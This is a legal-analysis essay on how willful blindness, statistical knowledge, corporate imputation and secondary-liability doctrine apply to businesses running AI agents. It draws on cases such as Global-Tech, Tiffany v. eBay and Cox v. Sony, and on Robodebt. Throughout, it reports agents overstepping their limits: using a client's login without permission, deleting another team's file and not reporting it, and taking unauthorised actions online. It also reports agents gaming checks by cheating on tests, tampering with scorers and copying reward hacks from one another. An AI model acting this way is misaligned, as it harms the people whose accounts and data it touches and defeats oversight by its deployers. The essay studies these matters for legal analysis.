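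The Canadian rule is stricter toward people who simply don't ask. In *Sansregret v. The Queen* (1985), a man broke into his former partner's home and threatened her, and she submitted to sex out of fear. She had reported a similar attack to the police weeks earlier. He said he believed she had consented. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld his rape conviction, holding that a person is willfully blind if he sees the need for an inquiry but declines to make it because he does not wish to know the truth. Under that definition, declining to ask can be enough, even if the person takes no active step to avoid the truth, such as changing his route to work.

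### Are the willfully blind as guilty as those who know?

Judges usually defend the doctrine by saying that refusing to look is as culpable as knowing. Kennedy called this a hard moral question. He compared a defence lawyer who knowingly lets a client lie on the witness stand with one who takes care never to find out whether the client is lying. People disagree about whether the second lawyer is just as culpable.

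David Luban, a legal philosopher, argued in *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) that whether refusing to look counts as knowing depends on why someone stays ignorant. A person he called a fox would go ahead even if she knew the facts, and avoids learning them so that she can plead ignorance later. An ostrich looks away because she can't face the decision that the facts would force on her, and might well have stopped if she had known. If the print shop's owner would have kept the agent running through the busy season even after seeing the client's complaint, her ignorance makes her no better than an owner who knew. But if she would have switched the agent off at once, treating her as knowing seems too harsh.

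It is difficult to prove what someone would have done. In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), Alexander Sarch focuses instead on the failure to find out. In his view, a willfully ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing one only if that failure is itself serious enough. This approach works better for judging deployers, because outsiders can often establish how burdensome checking would have been and what was at stake. An owner who won't make a five-minute phone call while her agent drains a client's account has less excuse than one who would have to close her shop for a week to investigate.

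In a 1994 article, Douglas Husak and Craig Callender denied that willful ignorance is always as bad as knowledge. Even if it were, they argued, courts would be expanding the crime if they convicted someone who didn't know under a statute that punishes people who act "knowingly", and citizens are entitled to rely on what the statute says. Kennedy cited the article in support of his own similar view.

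Treating willful blindness as knowledge is therefore justified for some people and not others, and the *Global-Tech* requirements only roughly separate the two groups. They exclude people who were merely careless, but not Luban's ostrich, who believed the worst, looked away on purpose and would have stopped if someone had told her. The objection is strongest when the defendant could go to prison. It is weaker when a plaintiff wants compensation or an injunction, because the law often grants those even when the defendant's conduct was not morally equivalent to deliberate wrongdoing.

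### Four deployers

Suppose that four companies each run a purchasing agent like the print shop's, and that each agent keeps using a client's login without permission.

At one company, a manager gets an alert about the login on Monday and switches off logging on Tuesday. This case is the closest to Janis changing his route to work. The company's lawyers would focus on what the manager believed, since a vague alert from a tool with many false alarms may have left her thinking nothing was wrong. They would also look for another reason for the switch-off. The company has a good defence if the IT department had scheduled it a month earlier to save storage costs, but probably not if the manager ordered it an hour after reading the alert and left every other log running.

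Another company tells its staff not to write reports about the agent's errors. This resembles Pentalpha's treatment of its lawyer, but the manager's position depends on what the instruction keeps from her. If employees tell her about the client's login over lunch instead, she knows about it, and the missing reports matter only as evidence that she wanted no record. If she has told them never to raise the subject, she may be willfully blind, provided that she already thought misuse highly probable. A rule the company adopted before it bought the agent would be more like the case of the child's gift-wrapped package. The company may be in a worse position than the manager, since its employees' knowledge may count as its own.

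A company that never set up monitoring usually isn't treated as knowing. It received no alert, so a plaintiff will struggle to show that anyone there believed misuse was highly probable. It had no log to switch off, so it took no action to avoid finding out and, like Janis, only failed to display curiosity. A plaintiff could cite the gun sellers or the man on the beach, but they had the suspicious facts in front of them. She would need something similar, such as a string of client complaints followed by a refusal to buy a cheap monitoring tool. Even then, she would have to persuade a court that declining to look was an active effort to avoid finding out.

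Awkwardly, this makes a company that installs monitoring, becomes alarmed and stops looking easier to convict than one that never monitored at all, although the second may have exposed its clients to the same danger for longer. Holding the second company liable would require a duty to monitor, which a plaintiff or regulator could enforce without proving what anyone believed.

The remaining company investigates the alert and wrongly concludes that all is well. Under the Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, jurors may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed the fact was false, or if the defendant was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". OpenAI's on-call staff on June 27 are closer to this company than to the others, since they traced the alert to its source before advising that the run could continue.

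The belief must be genuine, however, and a person can investigate in a way that avoids finding the truth. Jewell also searched the car, but he looked only in the obvious places and not in the void. He concluded only that the border guards would find nothing, without believing that there was nothing to find. Pentalpha paid for a legal study but withheld the one fact that would have made it useful. A jury may take the same view of a deployer's clean report if its engineers checked only the systems where they expected no trouble.

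### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia ran an automated debt collection scheme while warnings about its legality accumulated. The scheme used a simple calculation rather than an AI agent, but the officials in charge faced much the same choice as a deployer whose agent keeps misbehaving.

The scheme compared the income welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their income in tax records, often spreading the tax-record income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and then spent six months unemployed would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even while unemployed. She could then receive a demand to repay benefits she had been entitled to. The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023).

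Officials received legal warnings before the scheme began. The Department of Human Services, which would run it, described the plan in a June 2014 minute that mentioned no legislative obstacle. The Department of Social Services sought legal advice and learned in November that averaging income "did not accord with legislation". According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time. In February 2015 a brief to a minister nevertheless warned that the plan might require new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said no new legislation was needed.

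Once the scheme was running, members of the tribunal that reviews welfare decisions repeatedly ruled against averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme stayed in place despite these decisions and several official inquiries. The government did not appeal, although an appeal could have produced a published decision on whether averaging was lawful. In 2018 Social Services asked an outside law firm for advice, received an unfavourable draft, and never had it finalised. The scheme continued for another year, until the Federal Court ruled it unlawful in November 2019.

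The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported on July 7, 2023, and made 57 recommendations. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024) records its finding that the scheme gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act. In a preface that appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes remarked on how little interest there seemed to have been in the scheme's legality and described "dishonesty and collusion" to stop its lack of a legal basis from coming to light. The civil and criminal investigations of politicians and public servants that the Commission recommended have all ended, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

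The officials who read the November 2014 advice were not willfully blind, because they knew what it said. Those at Human Services who had not yet heard of it, and hadn't asked, were closer to the company without monitoring. The shelved draft of 2018 is a harder case. Sham made sure that his lawyer never wrote an unfavourable opinion, whereas the Australian officials already had one in draft and left it unfinished. They could still say that the department had no final advice against the scheme, but they were avoiding a record more than knowledge.

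The comparison is limited because these officials knew that the system was averaging incomes. They avoided finding out whether that was lawful, and ignorance of the law is rarely a defence to a crime. In some claims against public officials, however, Australian courts ask whether the official knew that he was exceeding his powers or was recklessly indifferent to whether he was. The shelved advice could matter a great deal in those claims.

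### Reading foresight from the machine

Even if a company never looked at what its agent was doing, the agent's records may contain warning signs. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts use such records to trace fault back to the people behind an AI system, without treating the system as a legal person. Courts would examine the system's goals as evidence of intent, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of foresight, and its safety design as evidence of care.

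Mukherjee and Chang's discussion of foresight bears most directly on willful blindness. Many AI systems produce risk scores or log warnings that an action may break a rule. If a system's logs contained a prediction that scraping copyrighted websites was the most efficient way to complete a task, Mukherjee and Chang would not let its developer call the scraping unforeseeable. They compare the developer to a drug company whose own clinical data predicted a side effect. They also cite *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that lacked radios for receiving weather warnings. They consider the developer's position arguably weaker than the tugboat operator's, because the developer already has the warnings and ignores them.

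Unread logs would help a plaintiff who alleges negligence. They would help much less where a statute requires knowledge, because they show only what the defendant should have known (constructive knowledge). *Global-Tech* requires proof of what the defendant believed. A log can help prove this if someone opened it or if an alert from it reached a manager's phone.

Mukherjee and Chang also want to use the "embedded knowledge" in a model's training data, so that a developer who trains a system on documents about a risk cannot later claim ignorance of it. This goes too far if courts take it literally. Large language models learn from documents about almost every kind of wrongdoing, so nearly all misbehaviour would count as foreseeable, and courts could not tell developers who had a real warning from those who didn't.

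Relying on risk logs could also encourage deployers to keep fewer of them. The proposal partly addresses this by examining safety design, since a lack of reasonable safeguards can count as a breach of care. The company without monitoring would have trouble meeting that standard, even though nobody could show that it knew of any risk.

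## Does knowing how often an agent misbehaves count as knowing that it will?

A deployer may know how often its agent misbehaves without knowing of any particular incident. Suppose the print shop's owner reads before buying the agent that its model breaks the rules in 0.8% of test runs. She has no reason to expect trouble from any one order, but she plans to place hundreds. If the figure holds for her shop, at least one will almost certainly go wrong, and the client's lawyer will then argue that she knew it would.

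Courts distinguish specific knowledge of a particular wrong from general knowledge that such wrongs occur. The leading American cases are trademark and copyright disputes in which website operators knew that some users were breaking the law but often didn't know which ones.

### Fake Tiffany on eBay

The jeweller Tiffany surveyed "Tiffany" silver sold on eBay in 2004 and 2005 by buying pieces, and found that about three quarters of them were counterfeit. It sued eBay for contributory trademark infringement, which covers a business that keeps supplying its product to someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. The trial judge considered the survey flawed, but found that a significant portion of the listings were fake and that eBay knew of the problem in general terms.

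eBay won anyway. The appeals court's opinion in *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), available from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, requires some knowledge of "which particular listings are infringing or will infringe in the future". Tiffany's letters and survey had not identified sellers who were offering fakes at the time. When Tiffany did report a listing, eBay removed it within a day, and it suspended repeat offenders.

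Tiffany objected that this rule gave eBay no incentive to look for fakes. The judges replied that cheated buyers already gave eBay a reason to look, and that a service provider may not be willfully blind. If eBay had suspected fakes and deliberately avoided finding the listings or the sellers, they might have treated it as knowing about those sales. General suspicion can therefore count in law as specific knowledge if a company deliberately avoids learning the details. eBay had instead tried to find fakes, spending as much as $20 million a year on trust and safety and screening listings with about 90 Tiffany-related keywords.

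But the same appeals court held a landlord on Canal Street in New York liable in a 2021 case about counterfeit Omega watches. Although Omega had not shown that the landlord knew of a specific infringer, the landlord had been willfully blind to who the infringer was, as the law firm K&L Gates explains in *Manufacturers Must Not be Blind to Their Rights Against Counterfeiters*.

General knowledge also mattered to Tiffany's separate claim of false advertising. eBay had promoted Tiffany jewellery while knowing that much of it was fake, and the appeals court thought eBay's ignorance of which listings were fake was largely irrelevant to that claim. The trial judge later rejected the claim for lack of evidence that the advertisements had misled consumers. Still, a company risks a similar claim if it advertises an agent as always staying within budget while knowing how often the agent goes over.

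### YouTube's emails

Viacom, which owned several television networks, sued YouTube in 2007 over tens of thousands of video clips. American copyright law protects sites that host users' uploads. A site loses that protection if it knows of infringing material, or of facts that make the infringement apparent, and doesn't quickly remove it. YouTube employees had estimated that 75–80% of streams contained copyrighted material.

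In *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.*, Judge Cabranes (2012) held for the appeals court that such estimates were not enough by themselves. He reasoned that the statute must mean knowledge of specific material, because a site can remove a clip quickly only if it knows which clip to remove. The same requirement applies to "red flag" knowledge, where the site knows facts that would make a specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person.

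Emails about particular clips were much more damaging. When one founder brought up a CNN clip of the space shuttle, another, Steve Chen, replied that "we should just keep that stuff on the site" until a legal letter arrived. The third, Jawed Karim, suggested removing it "once we're bigger and better known". The judges thought these messages could allow a jury to find specific knowledge, if the clips were among those in the lawsuit.

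Under the statute, a site also need not monitor its service to keep its protection. Cabranes concluded that this limits the doctrine of willful blindness but does not abolish it. YouTube had no duty to search for infringing clips, but it could not deliberately avoid confirming what it strongly suspected about specific ones. In 2013 the trial court found neither specific knowledge nor willful blindness, according to midpage's summary in *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube* (2013).

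Deployers will want to rely on both cases, but their position differs from that of eBay and YouTube, which dealt with millions of strangers, many of them honest. A deployer runs its own agent and can restrict it without knowing which order will go wrong. It also lacks the statutory protection YouTube had. After an incident, it knows which agent misbehaved, much as eBay knew which sellers to suspend.

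The owner who has only read a failure rate is like eBay when it had Tiffany's survey. By Tuesday, when she has Monday's confirmation, she is more like eBay after a report about a particular seller. She could reply that suspending a dishonest seller doesn't harm honest ones, whereas stopping her agent would also stop hundreds of good orders. That is a reason to use caps and approvals rather than shut the agent down completely, but it hardly shows that she didn't know where the danger was.

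### From a small rate to a near certainty

Suppose an agent misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and that one run doesn't affect another. The chance that a single run goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* runs all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one incident is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Rates from the security startup Gray Swan show how quickly this number grows. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of test runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

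| Rate per run | At least one incident in 10 runs | In 100 runs | In 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 8% | 55% | 98% |
| 4.1% | 34% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 8.0% | 57% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Given a 98% chance that the agent would misbehave at least once, a prosecutor could argue that the print shop's owner nearly met the Model Penal Code's standard of practical certainty before the agent placed any orders. If that argument worked, anyone who ran even a very reliable agent often enough would be a knowing wrongdoer.

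### The builder who expects deaths

Kenneth Simons, an American law professor, examined this problem in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A builder who takes on a very large project may be sure, from industry figures, that some workers will die, but the law doesn't treat him as a knowing killer. It does treat a driver as one if he is in a hurry and so runs over a man lying in the road, even though the driver may be no more certain of a death than the builder.

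Simons thinks the difference is justified. The builder is certain only because he has added up many small risks, each of which may be acceptable given his precautions and the value of the building. A larger project increases the expected number of deaths, but he treats no individual worker any worse.

If courts looked only at the total risk, they could wrongly conclude that a careful builder comes closer than a careless one to knowing that he will kill someone. Suppose the careful builder employs 3,000 workers, each with a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying on the job. The formula gives a 95% chance of at least one death. If the careless builder employs ten workers, each with a one-in-fifty risk, the chance is only 18%, although each worker faces twenty times the risk.

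The answer is different when the risk is concentrated. A builder who knows that a particular shaft is about to collapse, and sends four people down it, can't defend himself with the project's average safety record. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* similarly suggests limiting the rule that substantial certainty of harm counts as intent. The rule would apply only where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group in a localised area.

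When the owner buys her agent, she is like the builder with the large project. After Monday the risk is much more concentrated, because she knows which client is exposed and how the agent got in. One incident still doesn't make another practically certain, so on Tuesday she is better described as reckless than as knowing. If the agent had used the login five days in a row and she had changed nothing, it would be much harder to deny that she knew it would do so on the sixth.

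One objection is that this favours companies that spread harm thinly over many strangers. The client who loses $4,000 is no better off because the loss might have fallen on someone else. But the builder can still be liable for recklessness or negligence, and the failure rate is useful evidence there because a deployer who has read it can't claim to have been unaware of the risk.

The court then has to ask whether the risk was justified. Running the agent more often increases both the expected harm and the benefit, so volume alone doesn't settle this. But higher volume makes a one-off precaution better value. If 0.8% of orders are bad, a spending control that blocks every bad order would stop about one in the first 100 orders and four in the first 500, for the same price.

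### How far can a deployer trust a test rate?

Gray Swan's scenarios are safety tests, so their rates can't be applied directly to a print shop. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Another form of cheating, tampering with the program that scores the task, would harm nobody outside the test.

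Ordinary work may give an agent fewer opportunities to cheat than a test that looks for cheating, but more access and more ways to do damage. An average can also hide large differences between scenarios. A model that cheated 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%. A business whose work resembled that one scenario would have an 89% chance of an incident within ten runs, while most others would face little risk.

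Estimates also vary widely between studies. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites earlier audits that found cheating in 0.3% of a hacking benchmark's logs and 3.4% of successful attempts, but its own study of 22 models found it in 37.1% of passes. Instructions not to cheat helped, with the strictest version reducing the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some models cheated more when told not to. A deployer who has added such an instruction has therefore reduced the risk but cannot assume it is gone.

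The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but they may not be when agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In a separate experiment, 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw.

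When agents copy each other in this way, incidents cluster. If 100 runs came in ten groups of ten, and the agents in each group always behaved the same way, a 0.8% rate would mean an 8% chance of any incident, compared with 55% if the runs were independent, but each incident would involve ten agents. Once a deployer has seen one agent cheat where others can see it, the published average no longer predicts well what the others will do.

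A defendant can use all of this to deny that it knew the misbehavior rate for its own business. Most of it no longer helps once the defendant has measured its own agent on its own work, because the plaintiff can then take a better figure than Gray Swan's from the defendant's files.

### What counts as notice?

Most deployers will learn about a risk from someone else. Providers often release a new model with a system card, a document that describes how they tested the model and what they found. A deployer who reads in the card that the model sometimes exceeds its instructions has general knowledge of the problem. If nobody at the company opened the card, it is evidence only of what the company should have known, as an unread log would be.

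A system card can also leave out an agent's misbehavior. Kouremetis points out that Anthropic reported a near-perfect pass rate on a hacking benchmark in its card for Claude Opus 4.6 without checking whether the model had cheated. A customer could hardly have learned of the cheating from that score.

It is more controversial to treat incidents at other companies as notice to a deployer. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that published cases of agents exceeding their instructions mean any deployer "knows or ought to know" that such harm can happen. They rely on negligence law, where it is usually enough that the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen. They conclude that a deployer can't use its agent's unpredictability as an excuse, because that unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk.

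This is persuasive for negligence, though a lot depends on how broadly one describes the kind of harm. The Hugging Face breach is a clear warning to a laboratory that tests hacking agents with the filters off. It warns a print shop only if the harm is described as agents sometimes ignoring limits, and a description that broad would give everyone notice of nearly everything. A report about the same model doing similar work is better evidence. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on the two companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation. A business that gives one of those models open access to the web should probably take note.

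None of this amounts to specific knowledge. "Knows or ought to know" covers both deployers who knew and deployers who should have known, and news of another company's incident usually proves only that a deployer should have known.

A complaint from someone the agent has harmed can give the owner specific knowledge that the news can't. Tiffany's general letters to eBay failed because they didn't identify the sellers, while its reports of particular listings identified items eBay could remove. An email from the client that only calls the shop's agents a menace is closer to the general letters. If the email includes Monday's order number and the owner ignores it, she will have trouble denying specific knowledge of that order.

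Complaints on public websites are weaker evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 237 of them as unauthorised access and 49 as misuse of credentials. The reports show that such things happen, but nobody can work out a rate from them without knowing how many runs went well.

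### Whose knowledge is the company's?

Under the ordinary American rule of imputation, a company is treated as knowing what its employee knows if the fact is material to the employee's duties, even if the employee never passes it on. The company therefore has knowledge of a rogue agent if an engineer whose job is to investigate alerts learns of it, but probably not if only a receptionist overhears engineers joking about it.

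On that rule, what OpenAI's on-call staff learned on June 27 is OpenAI's knowledge, whether or not they told their superiors, because it was their job to decide what the alert meant. But a court can impute only what they actually understood, and they may have seen the burst of scanning without realising that anything was wrong, since the test asks agents to hack. The appeals court that decided *Viacom* was similarly cautious in a 2016 case against the video site Vimeo. According to Hall Approved's *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC*, the court held that Vimeo did not have red flag knowledge merely because an employee had watched a video with a recognisable song in it.

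A company's knowledge is harder to prove when no single employee knew enough. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than that amount. Federal law required the bank to report these withdrawals, but it did not. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and others knew other parts, the bank knew them all. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, and the appeals court upheld the verdict, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so.

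This "collective knowledge" idea has had a mixed reception. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., threw out a verdict under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud on the government, because the jury instructions had allowed jurors to add together what several innocent employees knew. The judges thought this would punish a company for knowledge nobody had. In *Commonwealth Bank of Australia v. Kojic* (2016), an Australian appeals court refused to combine what two bank officers knew when neither had behaved unconscionably.

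The critics have the better argument where a statute requires a guilty mind. A company whose departments don't share information is badly run, and negligence law can deal with that. Treating it as a knowing wrongdoer ignores the difference between a company that failed to connect two facts and one that connected them and carried on. The *Bank of New England* rule is easier to defend if the company kept the facts apart on purpose, but in that case a plaintiff can argue willful blindness instead.

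For OpenAI, the disagreement affects whether a plaintiff can combine the internet access that one team saw in May with what the on-call staff found in June. If the same people knew about both, or a court combines them, the June finding looks like part of a pattern rather than an odd event in a hacking test. Even then, OpenAI would have known only that agents kept getting out, because the break-in at Hugging Face hadn't happened yet. So collective knowledge would do more to prove carelessness or recklessness than to help Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology show that OpenAI knew about that particular access.

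In California, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages from a company must generally show that an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault or approved the conduct. A managing agent is someone with real authority over company policy, which an on-call engineer is unlikely to have. If a warning reaches the on-call engineer but no one above them, the company can therefore be liable for ordinary damages but not punitive ones. This unfortunately gives executives a reason to avoid hearing about warnings, although directors have separate duties to make sure that serious ones reach them.

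Imputation also assumes that a person received the warning. Some companies now use AI models to sort alerts, and a model may close one as a false alarm before any employee sees it. Under the usual rule, a court would then have no employee's knowledge to attribute to the company. The plaintiff would have to argue instead that the company was negligent to let the model decide.

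## Is it enough to know about wrongdoing and keep providing the service?

A plaintiff who proves that a company knew about a wrong and carried on can still lose. The strongest recent authority for this is *Cox v. Sony*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on March 25, 2026. In that copyright case, an internet provider kept serving customers after thousands of complaints that they were pirating music. Companies that run or supply AI agents will want to rely on the decision, but they can do so mainly when someone else committed the wrong.

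### Thirteen strikes

In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record labels sent Cox Communications at least 163,148 notices alleging that its subscribers were sharing pirated files, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026). Each notice identified an account by its internet address. According to the National Law Review, Cox's policy was to warn subscribers after the second notice, suspend their service after further notices until they acknowledged the warning, and end it permanently after the thirteenth. In two years, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills, according to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026).

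The labels sued Cox in 2018. At the time, courts treated a company as a contributory infringer if it knew of someone's infringement and materially contributed to it. A Virginia jury found Cox liable in 2019 and awarded the labels $1 billion, almost $100,000 for each of more than 10,000 works (Stohr, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*, 2026).

An appeals court threw out the damages in 2024 because it rejected the jury's other finding, that Cox was vicariously liable. Vicarious liability in copyright law requires a direct profit from the infringement, and Cox's subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed. But the court upheld the finding of contributory infringement. Jurors had seen evidence that Cox traced repeat infringement to specific accounts, believed it would continue, and kept the accounts open "because it wanted to avoid losing revenue".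 The print shop's owner was in a similar position on Tuesday, when she left her agent running to save an hour a day.

All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways. One is inducement, where the provider actively encourages infringement through specific acts. The file-sharing company Grokster lost on this ground in 2005 because it had tried to attract former users of Napster, a similar program used mainly to share copyrighted music. The other is tailoring, where the service has no substantial lawful use. In 1984, the Court refused to hold Sony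 itself liable for selling video recorders that some buyers used to copy films, because the recorders also had substantial lawful uses.

Neither applied to Cox. Internet access has many lawful uses, and Cox had discouraged piracy, though weakly, through warnings and suspensions. Thomas also noted that when Congress makes one party liable for another's wrong, it ordinarily does so explicitly, and the Copyright Act contains no such provision.

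Scholars have generally criticized the opinion, even those who like the result. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, defend the outcome for companies that merely carry traffic, but think the majority distorted the ordinary meaning of "intent". Ochoa objects that Thomas treated a service like a product. Sony had no further involvement with a video recorder after selling it, whereas Cox dealt with its subscribers every month and could stop serving one when it learned what that subscriber was doing. A deployer has even more contact with its agent than Cox had with a subscriber, so a plaintiff would naturally start with this objection.

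Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed liability for no good reason. She would have let copyright owners argue that a provider had aided and abetted infringement, which means helping someone infringe with the intent that they succeed. A court can sometimes infer that intent if the defendant went ahead knowing that a wrong was substantially certain to follow. Cox didn't know enough to support that inference. After three notices about a family home, Cox might know that someone would use the connection for piracy again, but not which member of the household, or whether it was a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. It knew even less about connections that served a hospital or a university.

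Her reasoning would help the print shop's owner much less than the majority's would, because the owner knows which agent used the client's login and nobody else in the shop could have been responsible. The owner could still argue that one bad order doesn't make another substantially certain.

### Aiding and abetting a massacre

Sotomayor took her account of aiding and abetting partly from the Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal statute that covers anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove it.

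The justices began with a three-part test from an earlier appeals court decision, *Halberstam v. Welch*. Someone the defendant helped must have committed a wrongful act that caused an injury. The defendant must have been generally aware, when it helped, of its role in an illegal activity. And it must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong itself. Courts judge whether help was substantial by the nature of the wrong, the amount and duration of the help, and the defendant's presence, relationship with the wrongdoer, and state of mind. The justices read the test as a search for "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The more a defendant helped, the less proof of its knowledge and intent is needed to hold it liable, and vice versa.

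The family met the first two parts of the test and failed the third. ISIS had opened accounts like anyone else, and the recommendation algorithms matched its videos with interested viewers as they did any other content. The family did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. The Court described the companies' relationship with ISIS as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". Because the claim rested mainly on a failure to act, the Court required strong proof of both assistance and a guilty state of mind. Otherwise, a phone company that knew its customers were arranging crimes by phone would be liable for those crimes if it didn't cut the customers off.

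The Court left room for liability in other cases, as the excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The "Just Like Everyone Else" Test* show. A company might be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way or sold something dangerous. The Court's example was a distributor that had mailed far more morphine than normal to an illicit operation. The family's claims might also have had "more purchase" if they had identified an "independent duty in tort" to remove ISIS's content. But the justices added that such a duty would not turn distant inaction into aiding and abetting, so a plaintiff who can show a duty would do better to sue for negligence. Jackson wrote separately that the decision was "narrow in important respects". A student comment, *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies*, treats that remark as a reason to look at other areas of law.

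### Three companies and one agent

Both decisions are about secondary liability, or liability for helping or encouraging someone else's wrongdoing. How useful they are to an AI company therefore depends on the company's relationship to the agent.

Suppose the client complains to the provider of the print shop's AI model on Wednesday, quoting Monday's order number, and the provider keeps serving the shop. The provider is in much the same position as Cox because it sells a general-purpose model to the public on standard terms and, if other courts follow the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Perplexity's browser, the shop rather than the provider used the client's account. The provider could lose this protection if it advertised its agent as a way around spending limits, or sold an add-on whose only use is to log in with other people's passwords.

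Unlike Cox, which did nothing to make its subscribers want free music, the provider may have trained the agent in a way that made it ready to use a stranger's password. The client could therefore sue the provider for careless design. That claim would concern the provider's own conduct, and neither *Cox* nor *Taamneh* prevents it.

A platform that hosts agents built and run by other businesses is harder to classify. The social media companies in *Taamneh* were hosts too, and they won. But a host can usually remove a single agent without cutting off a whole household, and it may learn much about what each agent does. Continuing to promote a particular agent after complaints would be risky, because the *Taamneh* opinion mentions deliberate promotion of a terrorist group's content as a possible exception. The type of wrong also matters. If an agent on the platform sells counterfeit watches, the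 host is still subject to the trademark rule from Tiffany's case against eBay, under which specific knowledge can be enough. A host that also assigns the agents their tasks and decides when they run is closer to being a deployer.

A deployer that runs its own agent can't claim it only provided a service to a wrongdoer. Aiding and abetting requires a wrongdoer whom the defendant helped, and software isn't a legal person, so if anyone used the client's login, it was the print shop. The reasons for protecting Cox and Twitter don't apply to the shop either. Its owner chose the agent's task, gave it access to the inbox and received the paper, so she wasn't dealing with it at arm's length. Switching it off also wouldn't have cut off any innocent customer's internet access.

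This removes one defence, but the client still has to prove whatever mental state the particular wrong requires. For the same reason, *Cox* is of limited use to OpenAI in the lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach. No customer was running those agents, and California's computer crime law expressly covers someone who "causes" access to a computer, so a judge doesn't have to read secondary liability into a statute that doesn't mention it.

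Sometimes the infringer is someone other than the deployer. If the shop offers its customers a design agent and one of them uses it to copy a cartoon character onto T-shirts, the customer is the infringer, and the shop can rely on *Cox* as long as it didn't encourage the copying.

### Is an unpredictable agent like a stranger?

A defence lawyer could say that all this takes the word "tool" too literally, because an ordinary tool doesn't search email for a password. The owner supplied an internet connection, a budget and an instruction to use the shop's own account, all of them lawful, and the agent did something she neither asked for nor wanted. In that respect the agent resembles a Cox subscriber who broke the terms of service. Cox also knew far more about its subscribers' habits than the owner knew about her agent's on Monday. Mann, in SCOTUSblog's analysis of the decision, expects parties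 to cite *Cox* in disputes over "errant AI actors".

The resemblance is real, but it mainly helps to show what the owner could have foreseen. The dogs in *People v. Knoller* also acted on their own, and nobody claimed that their owner had told them to attack. The court asked how much she knew about the danger, rather than treating the dogs as independent wrongdoers she had merely housed. If courts treat agents the same way, a deployer's argument that the agent was unpredictable will be much weaker for Friday's order than for Monday's.

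A record label that can't sue Cox can still sue the subscriber. But if the print shop could treat its agent as an unrelated third party, the client would have nobody to sue except perhaps the provider. California also bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, and the claim that an agent was the real wrongdoer looks like the same argument.

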